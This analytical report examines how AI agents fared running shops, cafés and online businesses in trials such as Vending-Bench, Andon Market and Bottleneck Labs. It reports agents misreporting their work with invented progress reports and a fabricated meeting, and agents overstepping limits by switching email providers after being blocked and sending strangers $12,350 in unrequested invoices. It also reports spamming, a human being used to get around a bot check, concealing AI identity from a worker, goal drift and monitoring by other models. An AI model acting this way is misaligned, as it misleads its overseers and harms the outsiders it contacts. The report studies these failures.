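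More trials would help, because two shops are too few to tell whether Luna's problems come from the model, the location or the decision to sell candles. Businesses that are easier to run from a distance might do better. But the results will be useful only if owners also report their failures, and a company has less reason to do so than a research lab.

Wider use would also affect employees. At Andon Market, the workers have guaranteed pay and a legal employer other than Luna, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the one dismissal Luna recommended. Those protections come from how the lab set up its own shop, and other owners would have to decide whether to provide them.

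## Do agents fare better when the business is entirely online?

An agent running an online business can manage everything on a screen, with no kitchen or employees to oversee. So far, agents have not done markedly better online, which suggests that distance from the premises did not cause most of the failures in San Francisco and Stockholm. Online agents rarely end up with useless supplies, but they have sold very little, and many of their other mistakes resemble those made in the physical businesses.

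### T-shirts in the AI Village

The AI Village is a public project in which agents with their own computers pursue a goal while people watch online. In late June 2025, its organisers told four agents to open competing merchandise stores. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* reports that the store with the largest profit after about three weeks would win, and that the agents had no money for advertising. One organiser, Adam, let the agents use his details for sign-up steps that required a person.

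Adam later checked the stores' accounts with Printful, the company that printed the goods. AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) gives his figures.

| Agent | Revenue | Profit | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $564 | $126 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $198 | $68 | 8 |
| o3 | $111 | $39 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $106 | $22 | 4 |

All four stores made a profit, but this type of business is unlikely to lose money. Printful makes a shirt only after someone orders it, so the stores had no unsold stock, and the agents had no advertising budget to waste. The profit figures also leave out the cost of running the models.

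After the contest, Gemini tried to price a shirt below what Printful charges for it, the same kind of mistake that had cost Claudius money. Printful's website would not let it continue, and Gemini took this for a bug.

The agents lost a lot of time struggling to use web pages. Opus spent more than 75 minutes trying to create a store before a viewer pointed out that the name it had chosen was too long. Gemini complained of two weeks of system failures, but according to the editors' notes in AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, most of these were its own misclicks. Its scaffolding did have one real fault. Gemini also emailed the project's help desk and then ignored the reply. Most of the T-shirts went on sale in only one size because the agents had not clicked the buttons for the others, and one customer bought an XS that they could not wear.

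An agent can be wrong about its sales even when the shop is entirely online. o3 had eight orders but thought it had none, and Opus had 24 but thought it had far more. Adam suspected that o3 had not checked its orders page recently and that Opus was misreading the interface.

The agents also spread and believed false information. Opus advertised a "mystery discount" of 38.5%, but o3 tested Opus's checkout and published an article showing that the discount did not exist. Viewers told the agents that demand for squirrel merchandise was soaring and that a presidential decree subsidised Japanese bears. Gemini could have looked for the decree with its web browser, but it dropped its planned design, a neural network blooming like a flower, and drew a bear instead.

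The stores probably owed many of their sales to the project's followers. In a separate AI Village project, agents raised about $2,000 for charity one year and only $510 the next, although the later agents were much more capable. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* attributes the drop mainly to a loss of human interest, since people watching the agents had given most of the money in the first year.

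### A start-up staffed by agents

In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a software start-up, and described it in *WIRED* and on his podcast *Shell Game*. He told *Scientific American* that his co-founders and employees were all AI agents. The agents had no customers pressing them for discounts and no premises to look after, so their mistakes are evidence of how well agents do office work itself.

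*A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes how one agent gave Ratliff a made-up progress report. Such claims stayed in the agents' stored memories, where an agent could later read them as fact. Invented work can be harder to notice in a software company than in a shop, because an empty shelf exposes a made-up delivery, while a made-up round of user testing can go unnoticed until somebody asks to see the results.

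Another time, Ratliff made a joke in the company chat, and the agents treated it as a plan. They exchanged about 150 messages and used up $30 of computing credit. They had no reason to stop as long as each message prompted a reply, much like Claudius and Seymour Cash when they talked through the night. A limit on the number of messages would have ended the conversation.

According to Ratliff's *WIRED* article, HurumoAI's agents built a working prototype of Sloth Surf, a web app that browses the internet in place of a user who wants to procrastinate, then sends the user a summary.

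An older test, *TheAgentCompany* (2024), had already suggested that office work on a computer would be hard for agents. Xu, Song and colleagues simulated a small software firm with 175 tasks, such as writing code, filling in forms and getting information from colleagues. The best agent initially, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24% of them. One agent could not find the right person in the chat program, so it gave another user that person's name. By 2026, agents could build and launch a working online service within a day or two, and their main difficulty was getting anyone to pay for it.

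### Radio stations and Bengt

Andon Labs gave Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok a radio station each, with a budget of $20 and instructions to develop a radio personality and make a profit. The models chose the music and programmes, managed the money and dealt with listeners. Barrett Media (2026) reports that the stations together earned only a few hundred dollars in roughly six months. If the total was $300, each station would have averaged $12.50 a month.

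Gemini obtained the only real sponsorship, worth $45. Claude spent its budget on protest songs and tried to quit on air. Both had everything they needed to run a station, but attracting sponsors also takes a large enough audience, and $20 does not buy much publicity to build one.

Bengt, Andon Labs' office agent, had far more freedom. The founders told Latent Space that it is a version of the vending agent with unrestricted email and spending, a phone, a camera and a terminal for writing code. When they asked it to make some money, it immediately signed up on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, as both a worker and a customer, to find jobs it could resell at a higher price. It also started a design studio that tried to sell simple graphics for $100.

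Petersson judged that these ventures provided no value, and the founders gave no earnings for them. A portfolio page for Bengt, linked to Andon Labs, lists a game it built in under an hour and credits it with "100%" autonomy, but gives no revenue figures either.

Bengt did better when it had a definite job. When asked to get a gym assembled, it found a worker online, gave him instructions by phone, watched him through the camera and paid him ten times the minimum wage. The lab's *Towards a happy future with AI employers* acknowledges that Bengt did not tell the man it was an AI or that it was watching, an omission similar to Luna's with job applicants. The worker said afterwards that he had guessed from the voice and had no complaints. The job involved more physical work than anything else Bengt is known to have arranged, but it went better than the attempts to make money on the internet.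 Andon Labs had already decided what it wanted, and Bengt only had to find someone to do it.

### Businesses without customers

In 2026, a company called Bottleneck Labs ran two trials that gave agents fewer restrictions. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes the first, in which the model took over GutCheck, a simple iPhone app with 61 users, for 24 hours. The model had $350 and instructions to grow the business as much as possible. It ended with 66 users, no new revenue and $250.50 left. The headline gives the loss as $447, which presumably includes the cost of running the model.

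The agent spent most of the day looking for a way to advertise. Bot detection kept it off sites such as Reddit, and login errors hampered its attempts to buy ads from Apple and Meta. It then set up a $99.50 campaign in which 50 paid testers would install the app and get an incentive to buy it. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, taking it from $4.99 a year to free. It made these cuts to gain more users before the deadline, not because a customer had talked it into them, so an agent can give its product away without trying to please a customer.

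The agent had more success when it asked the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome whether it could promote the app on the group's forum. He agreed. When a bot check then blocked the agent, it asked him to post the message for it, and he agreed again.

In the second trial, seven models each received $300, a computer, email, a bank account and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. According to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the agents sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing, apart from $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. They spent about $360 on purchases, and the models cost around $2,800 to run. Most agents chose to sleep for most of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row.

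Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 did the most aggressive selling. It built a service that checks public software projects for problems and emailed free reports to their owners. When its email provider blocked it, it paid for another and sent 113 more messages before that provider blocked it too. It then turned to the payment company Stripe, which emails every invoice to the customer. After reasoning that this was "a legitimate sales action", it sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent and voided the invoices.

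Grok 4.5 collected the email addresses of people who had posted in a job-seekers' thread on the technology site Hacker News and offered to rewrite their résumés. One of them complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. In June, Backlund had told Latent Space that he worried about agents sending huge numbers of junk sales emails, and the trial confirmed that concern within months.

The seven businesses had only 11 genuine visitors between them, so the lack of revenue is weak evidence of whether the products were any good. If each visitor had a 3% chance of buying something, which would be respectable for an unknown website, the chance of no sales would still be 0.97¹¹, or about 72%.

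The rules of the trial that Andon Labs began on November 30 prevented the worst of this conduct. Faisal reports that they banned cold outreach (unsolicited sales messages) and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. The product also had to be something customers could not get just by asking a chatbot. Andon Labs published results for each business, and the totals are as follows.

| Model | Sales by five businesses | Total loss | Smallest and largest loss |
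|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $447 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $1,013 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $1,282 | $130 and $311 |

Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, so GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending only $65 per business on advertising, even though it sold nothing. An agent that left its $1,000 untouched would have beaten all three models, so the ranking is a poor measure of business ability over so short a period. Fable 5.2 was the only model that found more than one buyer. Its best-selling ventures, Santa Picked Up and Rescheck Desk, made four sales each, but across its five businesses it lost about $92 per sale. Its funeral-programme service made two sales and lost $503.

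Seventy-seven hours is also very little time for a new website. Some of the spending might have paid off if the trial had run longer.

### Online and physical businesses compared

Moving a business online changes some of the agents' problems much more than others.

| Problem | Physical businesses | Online businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts about the premises | Eggs for a café without a stove | None |
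| Unsold stock | Candles and rubber gloves | Mostly absent, as goods were digital or made to order |
| Invented facts | A made-up payment account | A made-up discount and progress report |
| Trust in false information | Forged board papers | Fake demand for bear T-shirts |
| Poor grasp of own records | Luna's forgotten handbook | o3's eight unnoticed orders |
| Finding customers | Partly solved by the location | The main obstacle |
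| Operating websites | A minor problem | Misclicks, bot checks and blocked accounts |
| Bother to outsiders | A useless sketch for the police | Thousands of emails and dozens of false invoices |

Concessions are hard to compare because most of the online agents had nobody to bargain with. Their record is therefore not evidence that they would resist a determined customer.

Differences in model and date also limit the comparison, but one pair is fairly close. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran the first office shop in the spring of 2025 and one of the AI Village stores that summer. It lost money in the office and made $68 online. The design of the online business explains the difference at least as well as the situated-limit reading does. In the office, the model bought metal cubes and sold them below cost, and it handed out discount codes on Slack. It had less opportunity for either mistake online, because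 the store held no stock and the organisers closed the chat to viewers during the contest.

Later trials suggest that agents fare worse online. The office shop had mostly profitable weeks by December 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while all fifteen online businesses lost money a year later despite using much stronger models. However, the office shop had been open for months and had customers in the same building, while the online businesses had to find customers within days. Backlund also told Latent Space that online commerce has a very low chance of success whether a human or an agent runs it.

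Being away from the premises therefore explains only a small part of the agents' trouble. A supporter of the situated-limit reading could answer that online agents are still far from their customers. People in the office told Claudius every day what they wanted to buy. Fable 5.2 had to guess that strangers would want same-day funeral programmes, and it could test that guess only by paying for advertisements. A fairer test would have one model sell the same goods in a shop and online for six months, with the same budget and no existing audience for either.

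## Why do agents lose track of a business over weeks?

The agent o3 overlooked eight T-shirt orders, and Luna stopped applying an attendance policy it had written. Both could have looked up the correct information but did not. Agents often start to lose track of a business when they overlook a fact, assume something else, and base their next decisions on the wrong assumption.

### Lost history and unread notes

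The simplest reason agents lose track is that old events drop out of the context window. Backlund and Petersson report that in the original Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled its 30,000-token memory after an average of 51 simulated days. From then on, each new message pushed out older text.

ReAct, the minimal scaffold in Shi and colleagues' MerchantBench, removes history more abruptly. It lets the history grow to 160,000 tokens, reminds the model to save anything important, and then deletes all but the latest 30,000 tokens. This removes more than 80% of the text at once, so the agent's knowledge of earlier months depends heavily on what it saved.

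When earlier text drops out of an agent's context window, the agent may not notice, because the remaining text may show no sign of a gap. A person who forgets the details of an order, by contrast, often still remembers placing it. Andon Labs found that its office agents sometimes gave customers false information about special orders because the correct facts no longer fit in the context window, or because the agent failed to check with a tool. Mona's repeated café orders may have had the same cause.

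Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing daily summaries may have helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet reason, even though it never reread them. They also tested GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. All three versions used the memory tools about equally often, although an agent that sees less of its history should rely more on notes. The one human player wrote down suppliers' email addresses and account numbers, which were likely to be useful later.

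### Learning only through text

A model's abilities depend on its weights, the numbers that developers set during training, and these stayed fixed while the agents in these trials worked. The agents could therefore learn on the job only by changing the text they would read later. This limit may be why Claudius went back to discount codes so soon after dropping them.

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such an agent can learn from its own notes. The researchers put 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on a simulated island with some blocks, a rock and a ring, and gave them no task for thirty hours. The software cleared the context every hour but kept each agent's files. Afterwards, each agent had an hour to build as many five-block towers as possible. Eight of the 13 built more than two, compared with two of 13 new agents with blank notes.

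Both groups used the same model, so the difference came from the notes. To confirm this, the researchers edited one agent's files to remove every mention of a technique for producing extra blocks. That agent's average fell from six towers to two.

Mistakes could also stay in the notes indefinitely, because the agents rarely deleted anything they had written. One agent had written that placing blocks on top of each other was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. It built significantly taller towers after the researchers erased this claim. This is good causal evidence that a false note can harm later work, although stacking blocks is much simpler than running a shop.

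### From a late delivery to the FBI

The Vending-Bench transcripts show how quickly one wrong belief can disrupt a business. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, the agent assumed its goods had arrived before they had. Order confirmations gave an expected delivery date, but the goods could arrive later that day, after the agent had told its sub-agent to stock the machine. The sub-agent then reported an error because the storage was empty.

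Sonnet also misread the bankruptcy limit as ten days without sales instead of ten days without paying the fee. It looked for a support team that did not exist and then announced that the business had closed.

The announcement had no effect, and the simulation kept charging $2 a day. Sonnet treated the charges as theft and emailed the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When the program prompted it to continue its mission, it replied that the business was dead and that only law enforcement could deal with it. Later it called the business "METAPHYSICALLY IMPOSSIBLE". The loss was $24, but more than three quarters of the run's 1,076 messages came after the closure notice.

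Most of these steps make some sense given the one before. If the business has closed, a further charge looks suspicious. But Sonnet did not test its original assumption by checking the storage again.

Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake. It checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It then emailed the supplier every day, shortened its deadlines from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.

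Other models failed less dramatically. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its tool commands in ordinary sentences instead of issuing them in the required format, and it continued for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended.

Agents rarely recovered. In one case, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. It then began narrating its own situation as a story, reread an old email, and saw from the date that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock the machine. It restocked and made some sales. The agent could have read that email at any time but had lacked a reason to look at it again.

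### How records keep errors alive

An agent that writes down a mistaken conclusion may stop collecting the evidence that would correct it. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that records a failure after an online service times out several times. The agent avoids the service in later sessions, so it never finds out whether the service works again. A shop agent could likewise avoid a supplier after one late delivery.

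In MerchantBench, a Qwen3.7-Max agent wrongly remembered on day 282 that the simulation would end on day 285. It stopped filling empty places in its shop with 83 days left, and corrected the mistake only after day 285 had passed. The agent could discover this error within days because the simulation continued past the date it expected. Claude Opus 4.8 believed that offering fewer products would attract more customers to the rest. No particular date would test this belief, and its shop shrank for most of the year.

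An agent may relearn a false rule after it has been deleted. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which a faulty rule shapes what the agent does, and the agent later derives the same rule from the record of its actions. Suppose an agent stocks no tea because it believes customers dislike it. Its records will show no tea sales, and a later review could take this as evidence that nobody wants tea. The paper reports associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account, which is weaker evidence than observing the whole cycle directly.

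An agent can update its memory from new evidence and still leave errors in it. *KEEPER* (2026) describes a household simulation in which an agent's memory had the agent in the wrong room and listed an unknown substance in an empty pot. A new observation contradicted both entries, but the agent corrected only the room. The wrong room later reappeared in its memory, although nothing in the simulation had changed.

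### The shopkeeper in a blue blazer

According to Anthropic, on the afternoon of March 31, 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius responded irritably and threatened to find another restocking service. During the night, it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs.

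The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything. In response, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

Claudius eventually realised that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting with security in which it learned that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. The meeting never happened. Claudius gave this explanation to the employees, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

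Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or why it ended. Parts of the setup were misleading, since Claudius's instructions described its messages as email when it was using Slack, but this does not explain why it claimed it would wear a blazer. As in the Vending-Bench breakdowns, the agent responded to a correction by inventing more details. This episode ended differently, because another invention gave Claudius a reason to return to normal. That invention also left the shop's notes with a record of a meeting that never happened, which a later copy of the agent could have read as fact.

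### Two copies of one model

A second agent can make drift worse if it accepts whatever the first one writes. Anthropic quotes one of the all-night "eternal transcendence" chats, in which Seymour Cash told Claudius that in 12 hours and 47 minutes they had gone from nothing to "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Claudius called this the "absolute pinnacle of achievement" and listed 27 notes recording their progress.

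Each enthusiastic message became part of the text that the other agent continued. Anthropic compares the result to a "spiritual bliss" state it described in its Claude 4 report, so the tendency was not specific to running a shop.

The same process can lead an agent to treat a small problem as an emergency. Andon Labs describes a chief executive agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 that was waiting for staff to handle some refunds. After about half an hour without a reply, it wrote of a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and the annihilation of its empire, and created many notes and tasks with almost no content. Andon Labs found that, in extreme cases, agents in this state stopped using their tools efficiently. The extra notes could also make useful ones harder to find later.

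Agreement between copies of an agent is weak evidence that a belief is true. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) points out that five agents repeating a claim may each have discovered it independently, or may have copied one outdated note. This applies to the later office shop, where several copies of Claudius shared some memory. If one copy wrongly recorded that a delivery had arrived, the others could repeat this to customers, and their messages might then seem to confirm it.

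### Does a full context window cause the breakdowns?

Backlund and Petersson tested whether agents break down because they have too much text to process. For each model, they compared the average day it stopped selling with the average day its memory filled up.

| Model | Memory full (day) | Sales stop (day) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 | +34 |
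| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 | +14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 | +6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 | −24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 | −86 |

Backlund and Petersson conclude that input length alone cannot explain the breakdowns. The correlation between the date an agent's memory fills and the date it stops selling is only 0.167, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. If growing input were the whole problem, performance should also decline while the memory is filling, but Sonnet kept selling for another 51 days after its memory was full.

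That conclusion seems right, but the low correlation supports it less than it appears to, because it depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. This higher correlation does not prove that a full memory causes breakdowns, because an agent that sends fewer messages per simulated day will tend to reach both dates later. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memory filled, which is also what one would expect if losing old information did some of the damage. Comparing individual runs would be more informative than comparing averages.

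In a more direct test of memory size, GPT-4o mini did worse with larger memories than with smaller ones. The size of the effect is uncertain because each setting had five runs and the results varied widely. Still, the finding suggests that showing a model more of its history does not reliably solve the problem, at least for a small model from 2024.

### Misled by earlier mistakes

The content of the history may matter more than its length. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. Each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning, and nearly all the models got the first step right. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

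The researchers then altered the models' earlier answers so that a chosen proportion were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were more accurate after a long, correct history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to produce likely continuations of text, and a series of mistakes is likely to be followed by another.

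Models that reason at length before answering did much better. The accuracy of the Qwen3 "thinking" models stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a business, however, o3-mini repeated the same useless sentence for most of a run, even though it is also a reasoning model.

Agents can lose track of their goals as well as of facts. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested models that managed a simulated investment fund and were told either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. News and emails then pushed them towards the competing goal. All four models drifted to some extent, and they became more likely to copy earlier patterns as the context grew. The best agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

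*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. It measured drift roughly as the share of the fund in the wrong stocks, so 20% would score 0.2. Every model except the older GPT-4o mini stayed close to zero over 30 steps of pressure.

The newer models did worse when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted it consistently across the fund experiments. In one version, most of the models recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. Models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, where they only had to put patients in order.

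This could matter to an owner who upgrades the model in a running shop, as Anthropic did, because the new model may continue bad practices it finds in the old model's records. For example, it might price new stock correctly but keep a discount policy that the old model should never have adopted.

### How rare errors add up

Even a very reliable agent can fail over a long run. Suppose it makes one fatal error per 1,000 steps on average, and it catches and repairs some of these errors in time. The chance that it survives the whole run is:

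Survival = (1 − error rate × share not repaired)^(number of steps)

With no repairs, the chance of surviving 2,000 steps is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%. If the agent repairs 90% of its errors, one in 10,000 steps is fatal, and the chance rises to 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%. The table also covers other run lengths and an agent that repairs half its errors.

| Steps | No repairs | 50% repaired | 90% repaired |
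|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 13.5% | 37% | 82% |
| 6,000 | 0.2% | 5% | 55% |

The original Vending-Bench allowed 2,000 messages, and a year in Vending-Bench 2 takes up to 6,000. Over runs this long, a good repair process can matter more than a slightly better model. As an invented example, suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of making an error that ends the run unless it is repaired. Without repairs, the agent has an even chance of surviving about 693 steps. If 90% of the errors are repaired, it has an even chance of surviving about 6,931.

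The formula assumes that errors are independent, but Sinha and colleagues found that one mistake makes the next more likely in models without extended reasoning. Repairs are not independent either. An agent that wrongly records a delivery and then checks its stock against the same record will find nothing wrong. If relying on the same records for work and checking reduces the share of repaired errors from 90% to 50%, survival over 2,000 steps falls from 82% to 37%.

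Linked errors also spread failures less evenly across runs. An agent with one error per 1,000 steps averages two errors in a 2,000-step run. If its errors come in bursts of five, about 67% of runs will have none, and the rest will average about six. This looks more like the results in Vending-Bench, where the same model could run the business well in one attempt and sell nothing in another. An owner who sees only one good run could easily overestimate such an agent.

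### Remedies tested so far

Clearer instructions are the easiest remedy, and they help agents stick to their goals. Arike and colleagues found that explicitly telling a model to pursue only its assigned goal significantly reduced drift in every case they tested. In Menon and colleagues' later experiments, a more explicit prompt largely stopped the drift in GPT-5-mini but made little difference to most other models. More forceful prompts also ended the all-night chats at Anthropic.

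Asking an agent to check itself is less reliable. Sinha and colleagues found that prompts to verify each answer did not fully stop earlier errors from misleading the models, but removing the earlier history helped. An agent running a shop cannot discard all of its history, because it needs to know what it has ordered and promised. Andon Labs sent its office agents a daily message asking them to reflect on their goals and actions, but they still made the errors described in its 2025 safety report.

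Better memory scaffolding has produced larger gains, as the Hermes scaffold did in MerchantBench. Hermes also turned experience into written procedures in 17 of 24 runs. Some of these procedures improved as evidence came in, while others accumulated duplicates.

Wang and colleagues tested an agent that stores what it did and how each task ended, but not every conclusion it drew. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves similar records and, if useful, writes advice based on them, then deletes the advice afterwards. The table gives success rates for one model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, on new tasks.

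| What the agent keeps | Household tasks | Online shopping | Science tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of past attempts | 84.4% | 50.7% | 43.8% |
| Rules drawn from them | 84.7% | 38.3% | 34.0% |
| Records and rules | 81.9% | 47.0% | 36.3% |
| Records, with temporary advice | 96.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |

With this model, temporary advice did best on all three kinds of task, and keeping rules alongside the records did worse than keeping the records alone. But with another model, Gemma-4-31B, keeping both records and rules did slightly better on the science tasks. An error can also survive in the records of what the agent did.

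In *Belief Memory*, an agent stores several possible conclusions, each with a probability. A shop agent might record a 60% chance that a supplier is unreliable, rather than recording it as a fact, so it still has a reason to try the supplier again. The method improved results in tests on long conversations and household tasks. Neither those tests nor Wang and colleagues' involved running a business, where an agent may have to wait weeks to learn whether a conclusion was wrong.

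## How much did humans help, and how would a human owner have done?

Better notes and clearer prompts help an agent keep track of a business, but in the live trials a person often did this for the agent. Employees, customers and Andon Labs staff stocked the shelves, approved payments and pointed out mistakes. The results therefore depend partly on their help, and are hard to judge without knowing how a human owner would have done.

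### The help in each trial

| Trial | Physical work | Money and legal matters | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop | Andon Labs and office staff stocked the machines | People checked purchases | A colleague stopped the onion contract, and staff removed the impostor chief executive |
| Andon Labs' office machines | Andon Labs restocked them | People made the final purchases, paid refunds and reviewed emails | Staff and customers reminded agents to make a profit |
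| *Wall Street Journal* machine | A reporter stocked it | The reporter returned the PlayStation | Andon Labs and Anthropic supplied a new version after a week |
| Andon Market | Attendants ran the shop floor | Andon Labs signed the lease and employs the staff | The lab told Luna to look for its handbook |
| Andon Café | Baristas made the coffee | Andon Labs provided the premises and budget | Baristas explained that they could not cook the eggs |
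| Fifteen online businesses | Almost none | Andon Labs provided accounts and cards | The rules allowed none |

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that the network was small enough for staff to monitor almost every customer interaction. Other language models also checked the agents' messages and reasoning for misconduct.

At Andon Market, the lab's staff also deal with personnel problems. Bloomberg gives the example of working out what to pay employees when Luna unexpectedly cancels their shifts. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said it needed approval for new opening hours and policy changes. It also said it had kept reordering bottled water until Leah Stamm of Andon Labs asked it to consider whether the shop needed any. Luna then cancelled the order and offered tap water.

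Luna's account is weak evidence because Luna gave the interview through its voice interface. That interface runs on a fast, cheap Google model that is more easily confused, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Luna had told another reporter that the shop sold tea when it did not.

### How help can hide failure

Human owners rely on employees and accountants too, so needing help does not by itself make an agent a bad manager. Knowing when to ask matters more. Bengt, the lab's office agent, found and paid someone to assemble a gym, as a competent manager would. But people were the first to notice the problems with the bottled water, the onion contract, the café's eggs, the Happy Hour and the forgotten handbook, and an owner who removed those people would also lose their corrections.

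Human review can make an agent look profitable when it isn't. Suppose a shop earns $400 a month before mistakes, and its agent proposes one purchase a month that would lose $500. If a reviewer stops four out of five of these purchases, the losses average $100 a month and the shop makes an average profit of $300. Without the reviewer, the same agent would lose the shop $100 a month. One agent agreed to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but this never appeared as a loss because a reviewer stopped the sale.

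Human help can also make it unclear who had a good idea. Luna's arrangements with local artists are among its better decisions, but Bloomberg reports that an employee, Felix Johnson (called Felix Carson in later articles), helped start the programme that displays their paintings. Luna approved the programme and negotiates terms with the artists. Both deserve some credit, but the shop's results do not show how much each contributed.

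### Unusual customers

Some customers made the agents look worse than they would have in an ordinary shop. Andon Labs sees an advantage in placing its machines at AI companies, where many people enjoy tricking a model, but acknowledges this may make the trials less realistic. Anthropic reports that its employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price and got Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji. Few ordinary snack-machine customers would go to that trouble. The giveaways are good evidence that people can manipulate these agents, but they don't help much in estimating how much a typical shop would lose.

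Other customers made the agents look better. Someone warned the Happy Hour agent about its finances, and an Anthropic employee knew about the Onion Futures Act. People also visited the shop and the café because an AI ran them.

That attraction seems to have faded in Stockholm. The café took in its first $5,700 in less than four weeks, an average of more than $200 a day. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November it had fewer than ten purchases on most days. Ten purchases would have to average over $20 each to match the early daily sales. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

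### What Andon Market really costs

Andon Market had just under $62,000 of its original $100,000 left in September, about five months after it opened. Its balance had fallen by about $7,600 a month, and at that rate the money would last another eight months. But the first weeks were unusually expensive. Bloomberg put the loss at around $13,000 in late April, so the balance fell by about $25,000 over the next four and a half months, or $5,600 a month. At that rate, the money would last about eleven months.

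Neither estimate seems to include all the costs. If the $25,000 of revenue went into the same account, the shop spent about $63,000. Bloomberg gives the rent as $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months, and Schäfer reports about $26,000 in model costs. Together these come to $63,500 before any stock or wages, so Andon Labs probably pays some of the bills from other funds. Bloomberg reports that the lab committed to the rent before giving Luna its budget and that it legally pays the workers.

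The table shows the estimated monthly loss for the shop if it paid for everything, and for a human owner with the same sales. It assumes a 35% margin, since Luna told Sherwood News it was aiming for the mid-30s, and one attendant at a time for eight hours a day. The attendant earns $24 an hour, the wage Johnson negotiated after Luna offered $21. The human owner takes no salary.

| Monthly item | Luna | Human owner with an attendant | Human owner who serves customers |
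|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of goods | −$3,250 | −$3,250 | −$3,250 |
| Rent | −$7,500 | −$7,500 | −$7,500 |
| Attendant | −$5,800 | −$5,800 | – |
| Language models | −$5,200 | – | – |
| Result | −$16,750 | −$11,550 | −$5,750 |
| How long $100,000 would last | 6 months | 9 months | 17 months |

These rough figures leave out taxes, opening costs and unsold stock. They suggest that a human owner with the same lease and sales would also have lost money, though more slowly. The owner's advantage in the last column comes mostly from working without pay, which many new shop owners do but few can keep up for long.

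Bloomberg reports that Luna estimated the shop needed about $500 a day to start breaking even. If that meant sales, the target was too low, because a 35% margin would leave $175 after paying for the goods, and the rent alone is $250 a day. The shop was selling about $167 a day, while an owner working without pay or staff would need sales of about $714 a day to cover the rent.

A human would have had to sell more than four times as much as Luna just to pay the rent. An experienced shopkeeper might have chosen more popular goods and put up a sign sooner, but might also have refused the lease, which Andon Labs chose. The shop's losses therefore only partly reflect Luna's ability.

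### How often do human businesses fail?

Figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics have long shown that about a fifth of new business establishments close within a year and about half within five years. *Only the Bad Die Young* (Luo and Stark, 2014) used the bureau's records for the western United States and found that 17% of independent full-service restaurants failed in their first year, compared with 19% of other new service businesses. These figures are only loosely comparable to a café with a few employees, and Swedish rates may differ.

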